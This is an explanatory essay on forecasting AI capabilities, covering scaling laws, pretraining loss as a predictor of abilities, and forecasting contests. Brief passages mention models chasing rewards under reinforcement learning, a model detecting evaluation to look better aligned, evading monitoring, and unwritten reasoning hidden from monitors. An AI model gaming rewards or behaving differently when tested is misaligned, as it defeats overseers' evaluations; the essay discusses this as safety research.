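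This is strong evidence that abilities rise together in a regular way, but it isn't quite a forecast of what a future model can do. The formula requires the new model's scores on the standard tests, which are available only after training. To use it earlier, a developer must also predict those scores from computation. Ruan and colleagues found that the first number rises in a straight line with the logarithm of computation within a family, so a developer can make this prediction for a larger model in a known family. For a new family, nobody knows the line beforehand. Berti and colleagues describe a related approach by Zhang and colleagues (2024), who use simpler tasks as stand-ins for the task they want to predict. They found emergent abilities harder to predict than others, though not entirely unpredictable.

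### How often task scores follow a simple law

Successful examples are weak evidence of how often forecasting works, because researchers can choose tests with predictable scores. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, therefore re-examined all 46 tests in an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) closely followed a simple law, meaning a straight line after a standard transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, fluctuated heavily, showed no trend or improved suddenly.

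The 39% is a count of curve shapes, so the other 61% of abilities are not necessarily unpredictable. Lourie and colleagues count an S-shaped curve as irregular, although the two-step method can fit one. Small or badly made tests also produce irregular curves. But the figure may also be too optimistic, because a law that closely fits all the existing points can still fail beyond them, as the two-step curves did in the 2025 comparison.

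Results on the same test can follow a scaling law for one research group and not for another. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tests that two groups had used on similar models. On CommonsenseQA, one group's results rose and fell while the other's followed a clean curve. The groups' setups differed in the number of answer options, among other things. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's results showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

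The text researchers use to measure loss also matters. For CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on one collection of web text looked better than models trained on another when researchers measured loss on ordinary prose, but worse when they measured it on computer code. A forecaster therefore has to show that a law holds for the particular test, data and set-up before relying on it.

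### Tuning the small models

Some failed forecasts may come from carelessly trained small models. Before each run, developers choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters under hundreds of settings, fitted a scaling law to the best results and tested it on models of up to 268 million. The outcome depended on how many configurations they tried at each scale:

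| Configurations tried | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No scaling law visible |
| 16 | Too much noise to estimate one |
| 64 | A clear law that extrapolates poorly |
| 256 | An accurate law |

Small models are hard to tune because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would include at least one of these settings 28% of the time for the smaller model and 73% of the time for the larger. If a researcher tries only a few settings, the small models look worse than they should and the curve bends in the wrong place.

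The remedy takes little computation. One run with a billion parameters uses as much computation as about 65,000 runs with 4 million, so trying 256 settings at the smallest size takes less than half a percent of that.

Good tuning did not make long extrapolations reliable. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to several separate samples, each with 128 runs at each of four sizes. The curves agreed near the data but spread apart beyond it, because each fit gave a different estimate of the floor. Uncertainty about the floor can even reverse a conclusion. When they compared two places to put a network's normalisation layers, which keep its internal numbers stable, one design scaled better in the range they tested. The other appeared to win eventually if they fitted a separate floor for each design, but not if they assumed a common floor.

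All of this concerns pretraining loss, which is the easy part of the problem. Careful tuning would probably make the first step of a two-step forecast more reliable, but it would not have helped Bhagia and colleagues' small models answer multiple-choice questions by letter.

### What a forecaster must already have

All of these methods predict the score on an existing test. This limits them less for abilities that people can imagine, because they can write a test before models do well on it. APPS, for example, existed before any Llama 2 model could do much of it. But if no one has thought to test an ability, these methods have no loss to measure, no successes to count and no examples for fine-tuning.

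Dangerous abilities are also difficult to forecast, even when people can describe them. To use fine-tuning to forecast when a model could write a working cyberattack, a developer would have to train models on hundreds of solved examples. To forecast by counting rare successes, the developer would need a safe, automatic way to check whether each attack works.

| Method | What the test must provide | What existing models must provide | Longest forecast checked |
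|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step fit | Right answers on which to measure loss | Small models of the same type, with scores that have begun to rise | A 32-billion-parameter model, from runs with 0.45% of its computation |
| OpenAI's fit of pass rates | Answers that a computer can check | At least one success by every model on every problem | 1,000 times the computation |
| PassUntil | Answers that a computer can check and a model cannot guess | Some successes within 100,000 attempts | About 2.6 times the computation |
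| Fine-tuning | Hundreds of solved examples as well as test questions | Checkpoints that gain the ability when fine-tuned | 4.3 times the computation |
| Slice-and-Sandwich | Multiple-choice questions of varied difficulty | Many models below a threshold whose position is known | The largest of 56 existing models |
| Laws across public models | Scores from dozens of models | Scores on standard tests, including those of the model to be forecast | Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters |

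## Whether pretraining loss shows where new abilities appear

Snell and colleagues stated their forecasts as a value of the pretraining loss at which an ability should appear. This reflects a more general hypothesis, that an ability appears when a model's loss falls below a certain value, whatever combination of size and training text produced that loss. If so, loss is a better control parameter than size. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives the same loss to three very different models:

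| Parameters | Tokens | Computation (operations) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 5.0 trillion | 9.0 × 10²³ | 1.97 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.97 |
| 200 billion | 640 billion | 7.7 × 10²³ | 1.97 |

If an ability appears at a loss of 1.97, the model size at which it appears could be 30, 70 or 200 billion parameters, depending on how the developer trained the model. This may be why a PaLM model scored above chance on tasks where larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not.

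### Equal loss and equal abilities

In an early statement of the hypothesis, Du and colleagues (2024) proposed calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. In their experiments, models of different sizes did about equally well on a task when their losses were equal, and on some tasks scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss passed a certain value. They added that nobody could have predicted an emergent ability by extrapolating from the models with higher loss. The original hypothesis is therefore that a threshold exists, and it leaves open how to find it beforehand.

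Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) found that models with equal loss have equal abilities if they were pretrained on the same data. According to Lourie and colleagues, this held across changes in scale, training settings, network design and even the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Lourie and colleagues call this the perplexity-capability correspondence and assume it in their own work on small models. They add that it holds even when the abilities are hard to predict.

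The quantization model may explain why the comparison only works for models trained on the same data. If models learn skills in order of usefulness, the loss shows how far a model has got in that order. Two models trained on the same text share the same order, so equal losses mean roughly equal skills. Different skills are useful for predicting code and novels, so a model trained mostly on code can have the same loss as one trained mostly on novels but different skills.

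Even when models are trained on the same data, pretraining loss tracks ability less closely for a single model than for the average of many. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, the restarted copies of Qwen fell into two groups by their scores on exam questions, but their ordinary training losses did not split this way. Loss is averaged over all text, so a difference that determines the score on one exam can easily have little effect on the average.

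### OpenAI's loss curve

The hypothesis became a matter of policy on 22 November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which included pretraining loss figures of a kind developers had rarely released. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) count 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. Pachocki describes pretraining as the stage that creates abilities, including ones that are hard to predict, and later training as a way of drawing them out.

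He links abilities to particular values of the loss, which he calls log-perplexity. The second column of the table converts each value into the typical probability that the model assigned to the right token.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive chain-of-thought reasoning |
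| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Further transformative abilities, not named |

Pachocki's best evidence for a threshold is the mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, so it had a record of earlier failures. The results began when the researchers upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, and then came one after another. But the new model may also have differed from the old one in its later training. Pachocki gives no success rates for the earlier models, so readers can't tell whether the success rate jumped or rose steeply.

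The other entries are weaker, because he matched abilities to losses after seeing both. He says it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at those losses. He also writes that he does not know which abilities will appear in the next window, and that OpenAI may not be testing for them yet.

The loss does help in estimating the date. Cotra and Denain fit two straight lines to OpenAI's loss curve, which fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The lowest published value, for an unreleased model of November 2026, is 0.732, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the exchange. OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months at the recent rate, or in about 17 months at the earlier one. Getting to 0.68 would take four months at the recent rate, or about 28 at the earlier one.

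It is hard to know which rate to use, since the recent trend line is based on less than a year of data. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to AI's own contributions to the work. In the post *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) would like to see the same losses plotted against training computation. Without that chart, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI moved along an existing scaling law or found a better one, and the two would give different forecasts.

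### Equal losses with unequal scores

Anthropic replied on 4 December through Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, who had helped to establish scaling laws for language models in 2020. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and set out what loss leaves out. His comparison uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score. 机器之心 gives these figures from it:

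| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, another Chinese report, has the same numbers, with the Claude scores rounded to 130, 133 and 140. Anthropic's index is also close to the public one, where Epoch AI scores GPT-4o at 128.8 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.0. The two companies' losses cannot be compared because they are in different units.

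Between GPT-4o and o3, the loss hardly changed but the score rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. If an ability appears at an index score of 140, then o1 has it at a loss of 0.904 and GPT-4.5 lacks it at 0.876, so no single loss threshold fits both models.

Loss still matters in this table. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, and neither was a reasoning model, so the comparison is fairer. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's summary that loss tends to give a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound. That seems about right to me for the OpenAI figures, though a handful of models is too few to establish a bound.

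Loss and score are also only loosely related among Anthropic's recent models, though on a smaller scale, so knowing the next model's exact loss would not be enough to predict its score to within a few points. An unreleased model of August 2026 had a loss of 0.238 and scored 175.8. Opus 5.5, released a month later, had a higher loss, 0.243, but scored higher, at 177.4. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the loss fell by only 0.002 and the score rose by 4.7 points. From Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2, the loss fell three times as much, but the score rose by only 2 points.

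### Why reinforcement learning does not show up in the loss

This is partly because developers measure pretraining loss before reinforcement learning starts, so the figure for o3 describes the model that o3 was built from. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. A base model might solve a hard problem in one attempt out of 50 and its trained successor in one out of two, even though both have the same pretraining loss.

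Longer reasoning escapes the measure for another reason. In a loss test the model has to assign a probability to the next token straight away, with no room for working. On a real task it may write thousands of tokens first, try several approaches and discard the ones that fail. Suppose that it can recognise a right answer when it finds one, as it can in programming when there are tests to run, and that its attempts are independent. To solve a problem half the time, it then needs this success rate per attempt:

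| Attempts allowed | Success rate needed per attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 6.7% |
| 100 | 0.7% |

If the success rate rises as loss falls, a model that can make 100 attempts passes 50% at a higher loss than a model that gets one. The threshold therefore depends on how much reasoning the model can do and how well it uses that reasoning. Pachocki accepts this limitation and lists chain-of-thought reasoning as an advance that greatly increases ability without reducing perplexity.

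His distinction between creating an ability and eliciting it could save the hypothesis. On this view, GPT-4o's base model already had the potential that o3 later showed, and the loss threshold marks when an ability becomes possible to elicit. Raschka similarly says that pretraining supplies knowledge and later training lets the model access it. This may well be true, but it makes the hypothesis much harder to test, because if a model at the right loss doesn't show the ability, one can always say that nobody has elicited it yet.

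### Two periods when loss and ability moved apart

Loss and ability both improve over the years, so they will correlate even if neither affects the other much. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes on AI at thezvi, raises this doubt about the mathematics results. Periods when either loss or ability changed pace are more informative.

The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models hardly fell between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, except in the larger GPT-4.5. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning.

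In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall several times faster, but the capability indexes of Epoch AI and METR showed no matching change in trend. Someone using the earlier relationship between loss and ability would have forecast a much larger jump than the indexes recorded.

*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish site Techkoll, summarises an explanation that METR researchers have suggested for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and capability measures. Models differ in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use a long series of output tokens, and the balance between the two has varied over time in OpenAI's models. Better use of many tokens could have driven the index before 2026, and better prediction could have contributed more since. METR offers this as a possibility, in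 a research note that had less review than its reports. Scoring the same models with and without room to reason could test it. If the explanation is right, the scores without reasoning should show a break in early 2026.

The apparent acceleration could also come from a change in the training mix. OpenAI measures loss on code, and a larger share of code in the mix would lower that loss more than loss on other subjects. Pachocki does not describe the mix for each model. Anthropic's loss, measured on different data, also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. This suggests that at least some of the acceleration is real.

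### The floor

Pachocki says that OpenAI does not know the floor for loss on its code, which corresponds to E in the Chinchilla formula. He expects that as models approach this floor, loss will seem to fall more slowly, but each small drop will correspond to a larger leap in intelligence.

The floor affects how to read the next window. The table shows how much of the loss above the floor each step would remove, for three floors chosen only for illustration.

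| Assumed floor | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 (0.99 to 0.91) | From 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 10% | 13% |
| 0.50 | 16% | 27% |
| 0.65 | 24% | 64% |

The coming step is about as big as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 if the floor is 0.20, but more than two and a half times as big if the floor is 0.65, in which case it covers most of what is left to learn from this code. Researchers cannot determine the floor from the curve, since Lourie and colleagues found that even well-tuned experiments gave different estimates of it. Equal distances on the loss axis therefore need not mean equal changes in ability, and one cannot predict the spacing of future abilities from the gaps between past ones.

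### The test text

Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI speakers who joke that a model is its loss on the company's code repository. They explain that if the test text resembles the training data, a change that only makes the model memorise better will seem to make it smarter. The company's internal code helps avoid this problem because they know it is not on the web.

Code, however, is a narrow sample of what models do. Pachocki notes that the loss on code is a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on. The same problem could affect comparisons between newer models whose training mixes differ. Loss on code also barely reflects some abilities. For example, a model that becomes much better at planning biology experiments may predict OpenAI's code no better than before.

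Loss per token is also hard to compare between models that use different tokenizers. Suppose one tokenizer cuts a piece of code into 1,000 tokens and a model predicts them with an average loss of 0.90, for a total of 900. A newer tokenizer cuts the same code into 950 longer tokens. A model that predicts the code equally well now has a loss of about 0.95 per token, and appears worse by more than half the gap in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published curve may not correct for this. If it does not, some of the flat stretch after GPT-4 hides real progress. He also mentions that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

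Microsoft avoided these problems in one case by using OpenAI's test set and tokenizer, with OpenAI's permission. Its MAI-2 base model had a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Giving both base models the same later training and comparing their abilities would be a good test of the hypothesis. For other companies, Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested measuring loss per byte of text, since the number of bytes does not depend on the tokenizer. That would put their losses on a common scale, but their training data would still differ.

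### Loss as a tool and as a limit

Pachocki published the curve to support his proposal that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and pass each limit only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Loss is attractive for this purpose because it does not saturate as benchmarks do, is available before reinforcement learning begins, and may give warning of abilities that nobody has tested for.

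Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He also prefers it to computation as a measure of ability. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold for a frontier model under laws in California and New York. Better algorithms had lowered the loss that a given amount of computation could reach.

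He objects to basing a limit on loss alone. A cap on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. Developers could also easily make their loss look worse without harming the finished product, for example by changing how the learning rate declines at the end of training. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so nothing would discourage this. Developers would have more reason not to make a model look weaker on a capability index, because they would have to either sell a worse product or lie about the results.

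Kaplan also worries that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning, where one badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated audits, misaligned behaviour was rarer in models built on larger base models. The scores were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. As he says, this evidence is preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested, which could improve its score even if it were no better aligned. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add an index measured after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

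### Placing an ability on the axis in advance

Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, who objects that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" on the vertical axis of OpenAI's chart. Pachocki's account supports this. He had the losses, the models and a year of tests on open problems, but he does not claim to have known in advance that mathematical ability would appear at a loss of 0.76.

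Snell and colleagues are a partial exception to the objection, though they did not use OpenAI's chart. For small models and existing tests, they predicted, to within 0.1, the loss at which named abilities would appear. On OpenAI's chart, an error of 0.1 would be too large for a useful forecast, because it exceeds the difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The two sets of losses were measured on different text, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests how precise a useful forecast would need to be.

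Loss is a better guide to a model's general level, as long as the training data and later training stay similar. It may be best at predicting what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. According to 机器之心, OpenAI found that the number of tasks a model can do this way rises as loss falls, and Kaplan accepts the finding. This class of abilities matters for safety because people who monitor a model by reading its reasoning cannot see work that it does not write down.

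Loss helps predict the order in which abilities appear mainly after an earlier model has shown them. A developer who saw an ability arise at a loss of 1.97 in a model with 70 billion parameters could expect it from a model with 30 billion parameters trained on more of the same text, once its loss reached the same level. The company with the lowest loss has no earlier results to use, but companies that are catching up can use the leaders' results in a similar way, with more uncertainty because their data differ.

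To predict from first principles the loss at which a new ability will appear, a forecaster would have to know how much the ability helps a model predict the test text and which other skills the model must learn first. Nobody knows either for finding security flaws or proving theorems. Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 isn't tied to a specific ability, so almost any impressive result within it would seem to confirm the forecast. A falsifiable forecast would also have to specify the ability, the test for it and how much training will follow pretraining.

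## How forecasts made in advance have turned out

Some forecasters have been more specific than Pachocki and published predictions with a number and a date, and many of those dates have passed. Most of these forecasters predicted the best score on an existing test. One can also check how well trends predict the general ability of the best models by a given date. There is the least evidence about how forecasts turn out for abilities that nobody had tested for at the time of the forecast.

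### Turning a scale into a date

A scaling law relates ability to scale, not to time. To get a date from it, a forecaster also has to predict how much computation developers will buy and how fast better methods will reduce the computation an ability requires. The two effects multiply. Suppose an ability needs 100 times the computation of today's largest training run, at today's efficiency. The growth rates in this table are made up:

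| Yearly growth in computation bought | Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until the ability appears |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 times | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | 3 times | 2.1 years |
| 4 times | 4 times | 1.7 years |

So a forecaster who knew the required scale exactly could still be wrong about the date by a year or more.

AI companies' revenue is hard to predict even one year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey of 421 people who made forecasts for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, which explains part of the miss. But many respondents assumed revenue would grow by a factor of two to three in a year, which gives at most $19.2 billion even from the correct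 starting figure. Revenue affects how much a company can spend on computation, though the two are not the same.

### The 2021 contest

In August 2021, Steinhardt's research group commissioned forecasts of the best score that any AI system would reach on four tests by 30 June of each of the next four years. The tests were MMLU; MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems that require a worked-out answer rather than a multiple-choice one; Something Something v2, which uses video; and adversarial CIFAR-10, which measures how well a system recognises images altered to fool it. The forecasters worked through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities, and each question had a prize pool of $5,000.

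Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) gives the first results:

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | Somewhat higher than forecast |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | Somewhat lower than forecast |

The best MATH score at the time of the forecasts was 6.9%. The forecasters expected it to pass 50% in 2025, but it did so about three years earlier. The results on MATH and MMLU both fell in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions.

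Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty a forecaster could express, which may have made the MMLU forecast look worse. That limit does not explain the miss on MATH. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, to predict the 2026 MATH score using software without the limit, and the June 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of their distribution. Steinhardt had thought the Hypermind forecasts for MATH were too optimistic.

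Google published Minerva's score of 50.3% on the exact day the forecasts fell due. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high rather than far too low. Forecasting a score for a fixed day therefore partly means forecasting when a company will publish.

In hindsight, the forecasters should have been less certain, because a score near zero on a new test may just mean that nobody has worked on it yet. One reader pointed out that when the forecasters made their predictions, researchers had tried few models on MATH, and none with chain-of-thought prompts. The same reader recalled that the best score on LAMBADA, an earlier language test, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication.

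### Later rounds and other contests

Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023 and scored them in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The best MATH score rose to 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did acceptably on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range. In July 2022 their median MMLU forecast for the following year was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two existing models would give 74.2%.

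His forecast for MATH was right partly for the wrong reasons. He expected gains from larger models and better chain-of-thought reasoning, and both happened. But he forgot that new models would also train on more data, and that a model with less specialised mathematical training than Minerva might set the record. These errors partly cancelled out. He also made the forecast in July 2022, just after Minerva, when the score had already risen from its initial low level. This made his task easier than that of the 2021 forecasters, much as OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding score was easier because every smaller model had already solved some of the problems.

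The longer-range forecasts from 2021 did badly. In *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, Barnett (2021) asked Metaculus users to predict the best score by January 2025, which turned out to be 94.8%. The Hypermind forecasters had predicted slightly more than 50% for a date six months later. The Metaculus crowd's last forecast was 95%, but users could revise their forecasts until the question closed on 1 January 2025, so that figure isn't evidence that they could predict the score years ahead.

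A larger tournament in 2022 had a similar outcome. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 169 people took part, some of them specialists in the subjects concerned and some superforecasters, meaning generalists with a strong record. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to what actually happened on three tests:

| Test | Specialists | Superforecasters |
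|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, on understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The same people overestimated progress in hydrogen production and carbon capture, so they were not pessimistic about all technology. Across all 38 resolved questions, which also covered climate and weapons, individual forecasters did no better than an algorithm that extended the current trend. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the algorithm. These results come mostly from questions about slow-moving quantities and rare events, so they may not hold for AI tests.

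Forecasts for 2025 were better. Epoch AI compares the survey's median forecasts with the best scores at the end of the year:

| Test | Score at time of forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics with checkable answers) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
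| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The FrontierMath forecast may be less remarkable than the score's twentyfold rise makes it look, because OpenAI's o3 reached 24% around the time of the survey and some respondents probably knew about most of the first leap. Epoch AI suggests that many Cybench forecasters did not extend the existing trend and expected developers to avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny. The respondents were also unusual, since the organisers recruited them mainly through a newsletter and social media, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Those who expected this sooner forecast the test scores no more accurately than those who expected it later.

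Always predicting faster progress would not reliably correct for these errors, because the forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and for altered images were too high. A review of Metaculus questions published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 settled AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. A rule based on the errors up to then would have led people to lower their forecasts just before Minerva, when they should have raised them.

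### How the general measures work

A single test covers a narrow range of ability, so forecasters also use measures built from many tasks. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR times people on a set of mostly software and research tasks, has each model attempt the same tasks, and fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of human time. If h is the horizon, a simple version of the curve is

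success rate = 1/(1 + t/h)

for a task that takes a person t minutes. A model with a horizon of one hour then succeeds on 67% of half-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. It reaches 80% only on 15-minute tasks, which is close to what METR found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

According to METR's estimates, as listed by Epoch AI, GPT-4 (March 2023) had a horizon of about 5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) had one of 4.8 hours, with an error range of 1.8 to 20 hours. The range is wide because Opus 4.5 succeeded on most of the tasks, leaving few failures from which to estimate the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Between these two models, the horizon doubled every 5.6 months on the central estimate. The doubling time would be 7.4 months if Opus 4.5's true horizon was at the bottom of its range and 4.1 months if it was at the top. Over the next two years, the slower rate would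 multiply the horizon by about 9 and the faster one by about 57.

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses item response theory, a method for scoring exams. Each model gets a capability c and each test a difficulty d, and a fitting program chooses all these numbers together so that they reproduce the known scores as well as possible:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

Here a is a number for each test that determines how steeply its scores rise. Two models that never took the same test can be compared through other models that link them. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

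The formula also shows why a test stops being useful. Take a test with a difficulty of 140, and suppose a is 0.2:

| Model's capability | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 130 | 12% |
| 140 | 50% |
| 150 | 88% |
| 160 | 98% |
| 170 | 99.8% |

The score easily separates a model at 140 from one at 150, but hardly distinguishes 160 from 170. If the answer key has a few errors, the score can't distinguish those two at all. As models improve, the index becomes less certain at the top, where forecasters need it, unless someone keeps writing harder tests.

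### The acceleration of 2024

To test whether progress had sped up, Epoch AI took the 17 models that set records on the index between late 2021 and late 2025. It tried 5,000 possible dates for a break in the trend and fitted two connected straight lines for each. The lines fit best with a break on 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, an acceleration that Epoch AI rounded to 90% in its headline.

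The acceleration is probably real, but its size and date are uncertain. The 90% intervals are 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the two rates and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. When the researchers resampled the data, two lines scored better than one in about 80% or 90% of the samples, depending on how heavily they penalised the extra line. They did not test a smooth exponential curve, which would also look like two lines of different slope. METR's time horizon showed a 40% acceleration too, but in October 2024.

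A forecast made in April 2024 by extending the old trend would have been about 13 points too low by November 2025. GPT-4 Turbo held the record in April 2024 with 127 points. At 8.3 points a year, the record would have reached about 141 by November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.

The newer trend has held up better than the older one, and after the break in 2024 a straight line predicted general ability one year ahead fairly well. Adding 15.5 points a year to Gemini 3 Pro's score gives a forecast of 169 points for November 2026. That month Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174 points, about four months ahead of the forecast. Gemini 3 Pro's score had an error range from 151.5 to 158.4, so error in the starting point could explain part of the gap. Epoch AI may also have recalculated the scale between the two scores. In September 2026, it had estimated the average rate since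 September 2024 at about 14 points a year.

### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave only selected companies access, because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic had built its own version of the capability index, using about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. On this index, the company's earlier models lay close to a straight line, and Mythos Preview was above that line.

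Anthropic tried three places for the break in the trend and found that the later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on the place. The estimates vary because so few models came after the break. For example, a gain of 8 points in two months is a rate of 48 points a year, but if the company had waited two more months to announce the same model, the rate would have been 24. The error bars for Mythos Preview were also wide, because most of the tests were too easy for it. Anthropic refitted the index using only the data available at each earlier release, to check whether every new model had looked like a break at first.

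Anthropic later put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above the earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, or roughly five months of progress at that rate. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only about one point above the trend.

Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that the jump should surprise nobody, because Mythos is larger than Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and so should lie above a trend based on smaller models. If so, the jump broke the trend over time but not necessarily the relation between scale and ability. The position of Opus 4.7 fits this explanation. Anthropic instead attributes the gains it can identify to specific, unpublished advances by its researchers. Outsiders can't separate the effects of size and research advances without knowing how much computation each model took.

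The more worrying possibility was that AI had started to speed up its own development, in which case past trends would soon be useless for predicting dates. Anthropic concluded that AI had not yet doubled the rate of progress. Its researchers said they had made the key advances without much help from the models they had then. In a survey, technical staff estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic estimated a smaller effect on overall progress because new ideas also need computation to test them. Staff impressions are weak evidence, and the company admitted that it could not publicly substantiate its account of the research.

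Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests into a separate index of security skills. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Many people at first thought the two models were equal, partly because some testers used an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models were near the top of the older tests. The gap became clear only after researchers published harder tests.

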